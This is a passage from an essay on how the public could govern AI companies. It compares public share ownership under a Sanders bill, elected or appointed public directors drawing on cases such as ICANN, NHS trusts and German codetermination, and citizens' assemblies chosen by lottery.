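Anthropic's larger promises are outside the fund. The company matches employees' pledges of stock to charity, giving three shares for each one pledged by some longer-serving staff, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In total, Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to public purposes. But employees choose the charities for their own gifts, and TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to groups in AI safety research and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective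 ways to do good. The gifts may greatly benefit the public without giving it any more control than other rich people's donations do.

### What the shares could decide

If a public fund bought half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have just under 25% of the general vote, since Financial Express puts the whole class at 49.9%. The founders' 50.1% would still decide the outcome. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that they couldn't change the result of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

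The fund could therefore spend several hundred billion dollars and elect no director on its own. If most of the founders left and their share expired, half of the Class A shares would carry half of the general vote, but the fund could still win only the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. Anthropic's own fund could not have voted even with Class A shares, because Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary.

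A government that wants influence over Anthropic would have to obtain the special shares or change the charter by law. Sanders's bill would do both. Companies would have to pay the tax in shares, in exact proportion to their existing stock, "including by class of interest", even if their charters say otherwise. The bill predates Anthropic's current share classes, but its wording seems to cover them.

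A literal reading would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share to the public fund. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% of the general vote equally, the fund would have 25.05% from its Class F share and 24.95% from its Class A shares, for a total of exactly half. Many small investors never vote, so the fund would probably win all three of those seats.

Anthropic would also have to issue a second Class T share. The Trust and the public fund would then have equal votes on the four remaining seats, and neither could fill one without the other's agreement. Directors normally stay in office until someone elects a successor, so a disagreement would leave the Trust's current choices in place. At OpenAI, the fund would get half of the Class N shares, whose holders appoint the company's directors. At both companies, the bill would put elected officials' nominees alongside the trustees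 and give each side a veto over new appointments.

In an ordinary company with one class of shares, the fund could fill every board seat. The bill requires the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow, and it would hold half the votes. If the candidates with the most votes win and some other shareholders don't vote, that is enough to elect the whole board. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Sanders, in a newspaper article before the bill, had promised the government only "an equal representation on each company's board". Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, endorses Sanders's fund and asks for a publicly chosen majority on each board, which the bill might already deliver.

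A separate part of the bill would change the two boards more directly by barring large AI companies from sharing any director or officer with an organisation that isn't one. The rule is mainly meant to split AI from the other businesses of companies such as Google, but it has no exception for charities or outside directors. The nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards would apparently have to leave one. Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust elected to Anthropic's board, would have to choose between Anthropic and running Novartis. Each company would have 90 days to comply.

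### Who would cast the votes

Sanders would give the votes to a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members from lists drawn up by leaders of Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

Several of these rules are better than anything at Anthropic or OpenAI. Commissioners could not own stock in a large AI company, have worked at one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job at one for five years afterwards. They would have to publish all their votes at least quarterly. Elected officials would choose the commissioners, which is a strong answer to the first of the six questions.

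Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a party that held the White House and Congress could pick all seven commissioners, as long as three of them were independents or friendly members of the other party. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, and a summary of the act calls them "bipartisan". But the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats and the speaker of the House the lists for the other three, and both posts normally belong to the majority party in their chamber.

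The limit on dismissals may not hold either. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to dismiss officials whom Congress had tried to protect. If a court struck down the limit, a president who wanted a model released could fire a commissioner the same week they voted to delay it.

The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank them. If an AI model replaced a million office workers but made hospitals safer, it would improve public safety and harm worker welfare, and the commissioners could defend voting for or against it. Their representatives on company boards would have legal protection when they pursued these goals at shareholders' expense. A citizen who thought they had neglected public safety would have no right under the bill to sue them.

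The reporting rules also have a gap. The commission would publish a yearly report on what each commissioner did on a company's board, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards. The reporting rules don't mention the representatives who would sit on them. Congress could fix this with a few words, and it should, because most decisions about AI models would come up at board level.

Norway has kept its politicians further from individual shareholder votes. Its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The central bank manages the fund under rules set by parliament and the finance ministry, and the fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a company. The fund publishes how it will vote five days before a shareholder meeting. In 2025 it announced that it would vote against Elon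 Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth up to $1 trillion, and gave its reasons, but more than 75% of the votes were in favor.

An ethics council appointed by the finance ministry may also recommend that the fund sell a company's shares, for example over serious human rights violations, and the central bank decides. The system worked without much trouble for two decades, until the big American technology companies became a large part of the fund. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules, partly because the government feared that the fund might have to sell its shares in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. When a fund depends on a few very valuable companies, objecting to what they do becomes expensive.

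The Intel deal is at the opposite extreme from Sanders's commission. The US government holds 10% of Intel but has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This reassures investors, but it means the public's stake mostly adds to the directors' power over other shareholders. If Altman's offer followed the same pattern, OpenAI's directors would gain a large, reliable block of votes.

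### Who receives the returns

Most supporters of public equity mention the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska set it up in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. Sanders's bill lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

These sums vary so much mainly because politicians decide them. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete with other spending in the budget. The legislature now usually draws about 5% of the fund's average value each year. It spends most of this on schools, police and other services, and pays out the rest as dividends. Alaskans still benefit from the services, but they can't count on a dividend of any particular size.

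Americans would be in a similar position under Sanders's bill. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the bill also lets Congress spend the money on other purposes, including health care and housing, so people would get that much only if all of it went to direct payments.

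It is also unclear where $350 billion in cash would come from each year. Alaska's fund earns interest, rent and dividends from a wide range of investments, while Sanders's fund would own shares in AI companies, many of which reinvest all of their money in growth. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so it would have to pay out 5% of its total value to give the fund 5% of the value of its holding. Anthropic, at a market value of $1.1 trillion, would have to pay out $55 billion a year. Its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

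The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, it would lose its decisive vote in the first year, and its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years. The yearly sales would be more than three times the size of Anthropic's record-breaking offering. For some years at least, the public would have to choose between large payments and control of the companies. Congress would face that choice every year, under pressure from voters who would notice a missed payment sooner than the fund's loss of voting power.

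Sanders's office points out that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose them, possibly in the same recession that cost them their jobs.

### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns half of an AI company loses money when it restrains that company. If a new safety rule cut Anthropic's market value by 10%, a fund with half of the stock would lose about $55 billion. Officials who had promised voters a dividend would have a reason to weaken the rule. The American Action Forum expects companies to exploit the government's stake by asking government-appointed directors to help them get public contracts or keep out new competitors.

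A direct stake in a few companies gives the government a reason to protect them from everybody else. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates profitable companies, but it taxes all of them, so it has little reason to favour any one.

Volkswagen is one example of how public ownership works in practice. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the company's votes and two seats on its supervisory board. In October 2015, soon after Volkswagen admitted cheating in diesel emissions tests, the state's premier, Stephan Weil, had to address the state parliament about the scandal while he sat on that board. His office first sent the company a draft of his speech. He later said Volkswagen had only checked facts and legal risks. Yet in 2018 prosecutors in the same state fined the company €1 billion, which went into the state's budget.

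The prosecutors had no part in running Volkswagen, which probably made it easier for them to act. The usual advice to governments, including in the OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies, is to separate the officials who manage shares from those who regulate. Sanders's commission would be a separate body, but it would sit within the Treasury, and the president would appoint both the commissioners and the heads of many agencies that deal with AI companies. Alaska and Norway avoid most of this conflict of interest because their funds own small stakes in thousands of companies.

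Another advantage of a broad fund is that its managers would have a financial reason to want AI companies to be careful. If an AI model helped criminals shut down banks and power stations, a fund that owned only AI stock would lose part of its money, but one that also owned the banks and power companies would lose far more. OpenAI's version of a public wealth fund does better than Sanders's on this point, but it would have less power over any one company.

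Owning shares in several rivals could also conflict with competition law. The American Action Forum notes that federal law generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because they might agree to stop competing. It doubts that the fund's directors could act independently if they all had the same goals. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the "competitive conduct" of rivals, but this may prevent it from doing what he most wants. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and one company that slows down alone will lose customers to the others. If the commission told both Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models by six months, their lawyers could call that a forbidden agreement between competitors.

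Public shareholders also face political pressure unrelated to the companies' products. Several American states put such pressure on their own pension funds during the Ben & Jerry's dispute. Voters in those states may have approved, but the episode suggests that a fund owning half of every AI company would probably not confine itself to safety and wages. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could complain to the seven commissioners, and perhaps to whole boards of directors.

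### Americans' shares in everyone's technology

Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource because companies built it from "humanity's collective intelligence", including centuries of books, songs and research. But the bill would pay only people in the United States. By this argument, a Nigerian novelist whose books helped train Claude has as good a claim as an American one.

The money would go much less far if the whole world shared it. Split among 8.2 billion people, Anthropic's $70 billion comes to less than $9 each. A yearly payout of $350 billion from Sanders's fund would be about $43 each, which would make little difference to most people in Boston but would help someone living on two or three dollars a day.

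Supporters can answer that the US Congress has no duty to give money to foreigners, and that other countries can tax AI companies' local sales or buy shares, as Singapore did. This is a fair defence of a national tax. But a national fund represents one nation, and a board of trustees whose stated beneficiary is humanity shouldn't treat one nation as if it were humanity. Anthropic's fund, though weak on control, could at least give money to people in any country.

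Voting rights raise the harder problem, because a commission that answers to American politicians might approve a model that is safe for American users but useful for spying on foreign ones. People outside the United States may prefer trustees with a mandate to serve humanity, even if nobody elected them.

### Constitutional limits on taking stock

A government that takes half of a company's stock can expect lawsuits. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. Courts don't usually treat a tax as a taking, however high it is. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to set aside part of their crop. Shareholders would argue that taking half of a company's stock is much more like taking the raisins than like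 collecting a tax. The government could correctly reply that the new shares issued to it never belonged to the shareholders, but their old shares would still lose about half of their value.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, with an exception for income taxes. A tax on owning property is the standard example of a direct tax, and dividing a tax on AI companies this way would be impractical because most of them are in a few states. Sanders's bill therefore describes the tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, but that tax was based on a company's income, while Sanders's is based on how much stock a company has. In *Moore v. United States* (2024) the Court upheld a tax on companies' undistributed foreign earnings but deliberately left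 open whether Congress may tax people's holdings, which a challenge to Sanders's tax would probably force it to decide.

A voluntary gift or a purchase at the market price would avoid both problems. But Altman and Anthropic have settled on 5%, which is too little to give the public control even if the shares carried voting rights. Buying the half that Sanders wants would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

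## Electing or appointing representatives of the public

In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to "a new governance board". He added that if he weren't involved, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

OpenAI never held the election. In May 2024 it set up a safety committee that included Altman. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the cognitive scientist Marcus quoted Altman's old remark alongside the announcement and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world". By then, The New Atlantis reports, Altman had suggested instead that major governments and trusted international institutions could write a document setting out what AI systems may and may not do, for developers to follow.

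Electing directors would cost far less than buying half of each AI company. An association of voters could hold a special share like the one that lets Anthropic's Trust elect directors. The election itself is the hard part, because somebody has to decide who may vote, check voters' identities, choose the candidates, set a turnout rule and fix the number of seats.

### Who may vote

AI affects nearly everybody, so any practical electorate leaves out some of the people it affects. A national election could use existing lists of citizens, but if only Americans elected a director of OpenAI, a teacher in Lagos would have no more say than she has now. An electorate of users would include the teacher if she has an account, but not a translator who lost her work to ChatGPT and refuses to use it.

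A company could give board seats to its workers, who are easy to identify and know a lot about its products. But many employees of AI companies own stock, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. The company could instead give seats to affected groups such as patients, writers and call-centre workers. Somebody would then have to decide which groups count, and those left out would have good reason to complain.

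*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that everyone should have a say in governing AI because it will affect everyone. It argues that elections are not enough, because people's involvement ends once they have voted, and supports arrangements in which citizens help set the agenda and share in decisions over months or years.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names and addresses, made the most ambitious attempt at a worldwide electorate. In 2000 it let internet users elect five of its directors. Membership was free to anyone with an email address and a postal address that ICANN could verify.

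Since 2004, many English hospitals have been NHS foundation trusts, public bodies with more independence from the health ministry. Each trust has a council of governors, most of them elected by local residents and patients who sign up as members. Staff also elect governors, and nearly all trusts enrol their employees as members automatically. In *10 years after NHS Foundation Trusts were created*, Berry (2014) found that few residents had joined at most of the trusts he examined closely.

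### Checking the voters

ICANN emailed each applicant a member number and a password, and mailed a code to their postal address. Applicants had to enter all three before they could vote. ICANN had planned for fewer than 10,000 members but received more than 158,000 applications (ICANN, 2000). Its computers couldn't handle the demand, so an unknown number of people failed to register. Only 76,502 people completed the process.

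The Carter Center, which usually monitors national elections, observed this one. Its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* describes the election as largely open and competitive, but says weaknesses in registration made it virtually impossible to judge whether the voter list was sound. A code sent by post can confirm that mail reaches an address, but not that everyone registered there exists.

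An AI company would find it harder to verify voters today, because software can now open accounts and hold conversations in large numbers. The company could ask for government identity documents, but hundreds of millions of people have none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded a company that scans people's irises to prove that each account belongs to a different human. If OpenAI used that system, he would have a stake in the company that decided who could vote.

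### Getting on the ballot

ICANN let candidates onto the ballot in two ways. A nominating committee appointed by the board picked 18 people. Another 161 put themselves forward, and each needed endorsements from 2% of the members in their region, with a minimum of 20 from at least two countries. ICANN had first proposed 10%, which critics thought would keep out everyone except the committee's choices. ICANN also limited each region to seven candidates.

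The lower threshold made a difference. Candidates nominated by members won in Europe and North America, while the committee's candidates won in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The North American winner was Karl Auerbach, an engineer and a fierce critic of ICANN. Voters ranked the candidates. In each round, the organisers eliminated the candidate with the fewest votes and transferred those votes to the voters' next choices. According to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000), Auerbach led with 1,075 votes, and his closest rivals had 771 and 725. His total was less than a third of the region's 3,449 votes, and he needed five rounds to reach a majority.

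ICANN kept its members' email addresses private, so outsiders had to campaign largely through web pages and a question-and-answer forum on ICANN's own site. An AI company would have even more influence over a campaign, because many voters would probably ask its chatbot about the candidates.

Governor elections at NHS trusts often had too few candidates. Berry examined 364 of these elections at 60 trusts in 2013 and found that half were uncontested. Of the 595 posts, 55 stayed empty. One election for a representative of young mental health patients drew four candidates but only three votes. An earlier UK government review found that 47% of governor seats were uncontested, up 24 percentage points from 2004.

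### Setting a turnout rule

A minimum turnout is meant to stop a small minority from deciding for everyone. Facebook adopted one in 2009 when, after a dispute over its terms of use, it promised to let users vote on major policy changes. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

| Vote | Active users | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
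|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | More than 600,000 | Most voters accepted Facebook's new terms |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | Most voters opposed the changes, and Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 88% opposed the changes, and Facebook adopted them |

The changes in December 2012 included abolishing the votes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice-president for communications, wrote that less than 1% of users had taken part, although the company had told them about the vote by email and in their news feeds. But Facebook had known since 2009 that the threshold was too high. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that a company official promised to lower it after the first vote. Three years later it was still 30%, and user growth had raised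 the number of votes needed from 60 million to 300 million.

Facebook's users didn't elect anybody, either. They could only choose between the existing policies and new ones that the company had written. Researchers quoted by IT Pro called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre" and suspected it was meant to ward off criticism.

The same rule would be even harder to meet at OpenAI. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so 360 million of them would have to vote, which is more than the population of the United States. Only India's general elections attract that many voters.

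Without a turnout threshold, a small organised group could win. If ChatGPT users voted at the same rate as Facebook's did in December 2012, about 800,000 people would vote, and a candidate in a two-way race would need just over 400,000 votes to win. A political party, a celebrity's fans or a government with a large staff of online propagandists could supply that many votes. At $10 each, a rich person could buy them for about $4 million, a small sum for a director's seat at a company worth $1.25 trillion.

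Organisers can get around this dilemma by measuring turnout only among people who register. ICANN's turnout was 44% by that measure, and the firm that ran the vote said 13–18% was normal for private elections. But only about one internet user in ten thousand had voted. In the contested NHS trust elections Berry studied, an average of 20.4% of members voted. *Why we need an NHS election day* (Berry, 2015) gives a figure of about 19% for 2014. This measure shows how many of the people interested enough to register voted, but registering doesn't make them typical of everyone else.

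When turnout was too low under Facebook's rule, the company could do as it liked, so it gained from users' indifference. A fairer rule would have kept the existing policy in place until enough people voted to change it. That doesn't work for electing directors, because somebody has to fill the seat. A better safeguard for elections would be to require that the winner have substantial support in several countries, so that an organised group would have to recruit voters in all of them.

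### How many seats the winners hold

Even a fair election may change very little if the winners are a small minority on the board. The table shows what representatives could do in several organisations.

| Organisation | Who chose the representatives | Their seats | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN, from 2000 | Registered internet users | 5 of 19 directors | Had ordinary board votes, including on new domain names |
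| NHS foundation trusts, from 2004 | Local members, patients and staff | Most of the council of governors | Appoint and remove the chair and other non-executive directors, and approve mergers |
| Union Pacific, from 1864 | The US president | 5 of 20 directors | Had ordinary board votes and seats on the board's committees |
| Comsat, from the 1960s | The US president, with the Senate's consent | 3 of 15 directors | Had ordinary board votes |
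| German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees | Employees | A third of the supervisory board | Help appoint and oversee the managers |

ICANN's users had expected to elect more directors than they did. The *Interim Report* (2001) of NAIS, a group of researchers and civil society organisations, notes that the original bylaws called for users to elect nine directors, just under half of the board. ICANN held elections for five of those seats and let four of its original directors stay in the others. In The Harvard Crimson's *Wilson's Tenure at ICANN Criticized* (2000), the law professor Michael Froomkin calls the four "board squatters".

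The elections ended after one round. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called them "fatally flawed" in his *President's Report* (February 2002). He argued that the world has no common list of voters and no consistent way to check who they are, and that a few thousand volunteers could not claim to speak for the public. He also complained that three years of argument about elections had used up money and staff time that ICANN needed for its technical work.

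Lynn wanted governments to nominate five of fifteen trustees instead. Mondaq's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal* reports that a board committee rejected that idea, but the committee didn't bring back the elections. The board then approved a reform that gave ordinary users an advisory committee with no vote, according to InternetNews' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*, and the five elected directors were too few to stop it.

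Still, a director can find out what an organization is doing even when the others outvote her. ICANN would not let Auerbach, one of its directors, inspect its corporate records unless he accepted its conditions, so he sued, and in 2002 a California court ruled for him. An advisory committee could not have brought that case, because the right to see the records belongs to directors.

That only helps if the director wants to know. Congress gave Union Pacific land and loans to build part of the first railway across the United States, and to protect the public's interest it put government directors on the company's board, who were not allowed to own its stock. The company's insiders paid Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they owned, far more than the work cost, and sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to members of Congress. One of the government directors, James Brooks, was himself a congressman,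 and in 1873 the House censured him for his part in the scandal.

Comsat was a private company that Congress created in 1962 to run communications satellites. Its stockholders elected twelve directors and the president appointed three. Early appointees included the head of the country's main union federation and the chairman of General Motors. The law gave each appointee one vote, like any other director, and didn't specify how they should represent the public. They could offer a different point of view in meetings but couldn't veto decisions.

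Directors chosen by the public would have the same legal duties as the rest of the board, so they couldn't simply carry out their voters' instructions, even at a public benefit corporation. They would also have to keep many of the company's secrets, which would make it hard for voters to judge their work.

A minority seat has the most influence when the other directors are evenly divided. A public director in the seat that was empty on Anthropic's board in 2026 could have decided any vote that split the Trust's directors from the stockholders' directors.

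### What worker directors changed in Germany

The best evidence on minority seats comes from Germany, where workers have elected directors for decades. A German company's supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers but doesn't run the business from day to day. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats, but the shareholders can secure the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties.

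Critics expected worker directors to push up wages and discourage investment, while supporters expected better pay and more secure jobs. Both predictions are hard to test by comparing companies with and without worker directors, because companies that have them tend to be bigger and older.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found a way around this problem in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give a third of their supervisory board seats to workers. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while most existing ones still had to comply. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. To account for other differences between older and younger firms, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose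 rules had not changed.

Worker directors did not raise wages or give workers a larger share of profits. Companies that had them built up substantially more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and outsourced less of their work. The effect on profitability was unclear.

Later research found similarly small effects elsewhere. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Productivity rose slightly, but workers were no less likely to quit, and any improvement in the quality of their jobs was small. In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that people earned more at companies with worker directors, but mainly because those companies were larger and had unions.

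In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the evidence and offered three explanations for the small effects. The laws give workers little real authority, since the shareholders' side can outvote them. Managers and workers in countries with these laws already consulted each other informally a lot. Wages depend largely on other institutions, such as collective bargaining between unions and employers. The extra investment in Germany may have come from better communication, because workers on the board could discuss an investment with managers and make commitments about it.

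The German results are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants public directors at an AI company. They suggest that a minority of outsiders on the board won't ruin a business, though investors often warn that outsiders will. But they give little reason to think that a few public directors would stop a product the majority wanted to sell. The comparison is also loose. The German firms in the 1994 study were small, and their workers wanted the company to survive because their jobs depended on it. A director elected by people who fear AI might want the company to grow more slowly or to stop altogether.

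### Voters or elected governments

England plans to replace elected governors with appointments by a minister. In July 2025 the government announced that foundation trusts would no longer need governors, a decision that NHS Providers' *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors* (2026) calls unexpected. The UK government's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet says that governors partly duplicate the work of national officials, and that trusts should choose more flexible ways of listening to patients. Under the bill, the health secretary would appoint the trusts' chairs and non-executive directors. The bill was still in the House of Lords in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page.

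When parliament debated the bill in June, Labour MP Peter Prinsley said governors had told him they were disappointed by how little influence they had (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026). Conservative MP Gregory Stafford sympathised with that view but wanted to give governors more power instead of abolishing them. Berry had made a similar suggestion in 2014, and thought more people might vote if they believed the result would change something.

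The governors already had a lot of formal power, since they could dismiss the chair. But they are unpaid volunteers who have to question full-time managers about complicated organisations. An elected council at an AI company would have the same problem unless it had its own expert staff.

Letting an elected government appoint the representatives makes use of an election people already vote in. About 60% of registered voters turned out for Britain's 2024 general election, three times the turnout in foundation trust elections. Governments can also find people with the right expertise and check their backgrounds. But voters in a general election are also weighing taxes, hospitals, immigration and much else. Few would change their vote because a minister had picked a poor director for an AI company, so the minister would have little to fear from them.

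Ministers may also appoint their friends. The Liberal Democrat Helen Morgan pointed out that the health secretary would be responsible for 143 chairs and roughly 1,000 non-executive directors, and warned that a bad health secretary could fill the NHS with people who shared his politics. Her party wanted civil servants to make the appointments. The Conservative Caroline Johnson replied that civil servants work for ministers anyway.

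Specialists have tended to prefer appointment. The Scottish Government's *Health Board Elections and Alternative Pilots* quotes a 1999 Canadian study that found "overwhelming" support for appointed members in the research literature and among the experts consulted. Experts may prefer appointment partly because they are the people governments appoint. But the Scottish review also quotes a more practical objection, that elections are expensive, hardly change a board's decisions and may attract only 10% of voters.

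A compromise is to let people elect a council that appoints the directors, as foundation trusts do. ICANN's board favoured a version of this in 1999, with regional voters choosing the council, but switched to direct elections in March 2000 after public interest groups objected. An elected council would have more time than ordinary voters to interview candidates, but it would be as easy to capture as a direct election.

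For companies with users worldwide, appointment by elected governments looks more workable than a global vote. Appointment doesn't need a new list of voters, and nobody can take over the process with 400,000 accounts. Direct election makes more sense for workers, because the employer knows who they are and they understand what they are voting on.

Appointments would be safer if no single party controlled them, which the commission in Sanders's bill doesn't guarantee. In Germany, the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, elects half of the Constitutional Court's judges, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, elects the other half. Both require a two-thirds majority. The judges serve a single twelve-year term, so they don't depend on the politicians who chose them for reappointment. A legislature could choose public directors the same way, though a shorter term would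 suit an industry that changes this fast.

Someone would still have to decide which legislatures take part. Suppose those of the United States, the European Union, India and Brazil each chose one director on a board of twelve. These legislatures represent about 2.5 billion people, roughly 30% of the world's population. Nigeria and Indonesia would have no seat, and the other eight directors could outvote the four chosen by legislatures.

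## Drawing a citizens' assembly by lot

A lottery avoids several problems with elections. It needs no candidates or campaigns, and nobody can win it by mobilising 400,000 supporters. Political theorists call this way of filling public posts sortition. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or, much less often, decisions.

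Governments already use the method widely. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites close to 600 local and national cases that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, documented over 20 years.

### From invitation to answer

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, is a good example of the procedure because 30 researchers sat in on it. Their study, Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, describes most of these steps in detail:

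1. *Invitation lottery.* The organisers contact a large random sample of the population. In France they generated 300,000 random phone numbers and reached 11,400 people.
2. *Volunteer pool.* People who are willing to serve give their age, education, home region and other details.
3. *Second lottery.* The organisers draw the members from the pool, within quotas that match the population. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.
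4. *Briefing.* Experts and interest groups present evidence and answer questions.
5. *Deliberation.* Members talk in small groups and full sessions, with trained facilitators, and draft their proposals.
6. *Vote.* The whole assembly votes on the drafts.
7. *Published answer.* The authority that called the assembly explains which proposals it will follow and why.

The French organisers planned six three-day sessions for 150 people and expected them to cost €4.5 million. A transport strike and the pandemic interrupted the work, and the members asked for a seventh session. The convention lasted nine months and cost €6.7 million, or a little over €2,000 per member for each day of meetings. Members received €84 a day, plus money for child care and lost income.

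Assemblies can be much shorter. In 2021 and 2022 the European Union held four panels of 200 people from all its member states. The panels deliberated in 24 languages for about six days, according to *The European Citizens' Assembly* (Berg, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2023).

### Evening out the odds

The second lottery is difficult to run fairly. People with degrees accept invitations more often than people without, so a panel drawn at random from the volunteers would have too many graduates. Quotas correct this, but they usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose three women and one man volunteer for two seats, and the quota requires one woman and one man. The man is certain to get a seat, while each woman has a one-in-three chance.

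The women's chances also depend on how the organisers run the draw. They could give each woman a one-in-three chance or always take the first woman on the list, and either method would satisfy the quota. In a pool of several hundred people with half a dozen kinds of quota, nobody would notice by eye if the draw were unfair in this way.

In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that volunteers' chances of selection can be very unequal. They tested LEGACY, a program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies, was using at the time. LEGACY filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. For one panel, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. Volunteers with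 many traits that were overrepresented in the pool had the lowest chances.

Their own program, LEXIMIN, draws a whole panel at once. It lists panels that meet every quota and gives each one a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of serving among the volunteers as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel according to the probabilities.

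No computer could list every possible panel, so LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery among them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It adds that panel and repeats until no panel would help. The result is provably as fair as the quotas allow. For the 110-seat panel, this took about an hour on a laptop and raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%.

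The draw can also take place in public. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999 and picked one by drawing three digits with lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN is open to manipulation because it raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones. A volunteer who falsely claims a trait that few others have may become almost certain of a seat. But a method that only limits high chances can leave many people with no chance of selection.

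LEXIMIN also chooses among relatively few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always serve together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. In principle, the organisers could do this by drawing names from a hat and starting again whenever the panel broke a quota. This would take far too long, so the new program uses mathematical shortcuts, which worked on 78 of 86 real cases. The volunteers' chances of being chosen are less equal than under LEXIMIN but more equal than under LEGACY.

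For an assembly with power over an AI company, this may be a good trade-off. A company or a foreign government would have a strong reason to plant or bribe members, and de Azevedo and Gölz point out that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder. The organisers would still need to check what volunteers say about themselves and supervise whoever does the recruiting. In 2018 Ireland's assembly had to drop seven new members because a polling firm's employee had recruited them through acquaintances.

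### What a hundred members can mirror

A perfect lottery for a 100-member assembly would draw from the whole population, and everyone drawn would agree to serve. If the population splits evenly on a question, such as whether to ban AI companions for children, the number of members on one side will vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. About 95% of draws fall within two standard deviations of 50, so one side will usually have between 40 and 60 members, a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

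That is a wide margin for a close decision. If 55% of the population opposed the release of a model, about 13% of such assemblies would still start with a majority in favour. Members may change their minds as they learn more, but a 51–49 vote is still weak evidence of what the public would decide. An assembly that makes binding decisions should need a larger majority.

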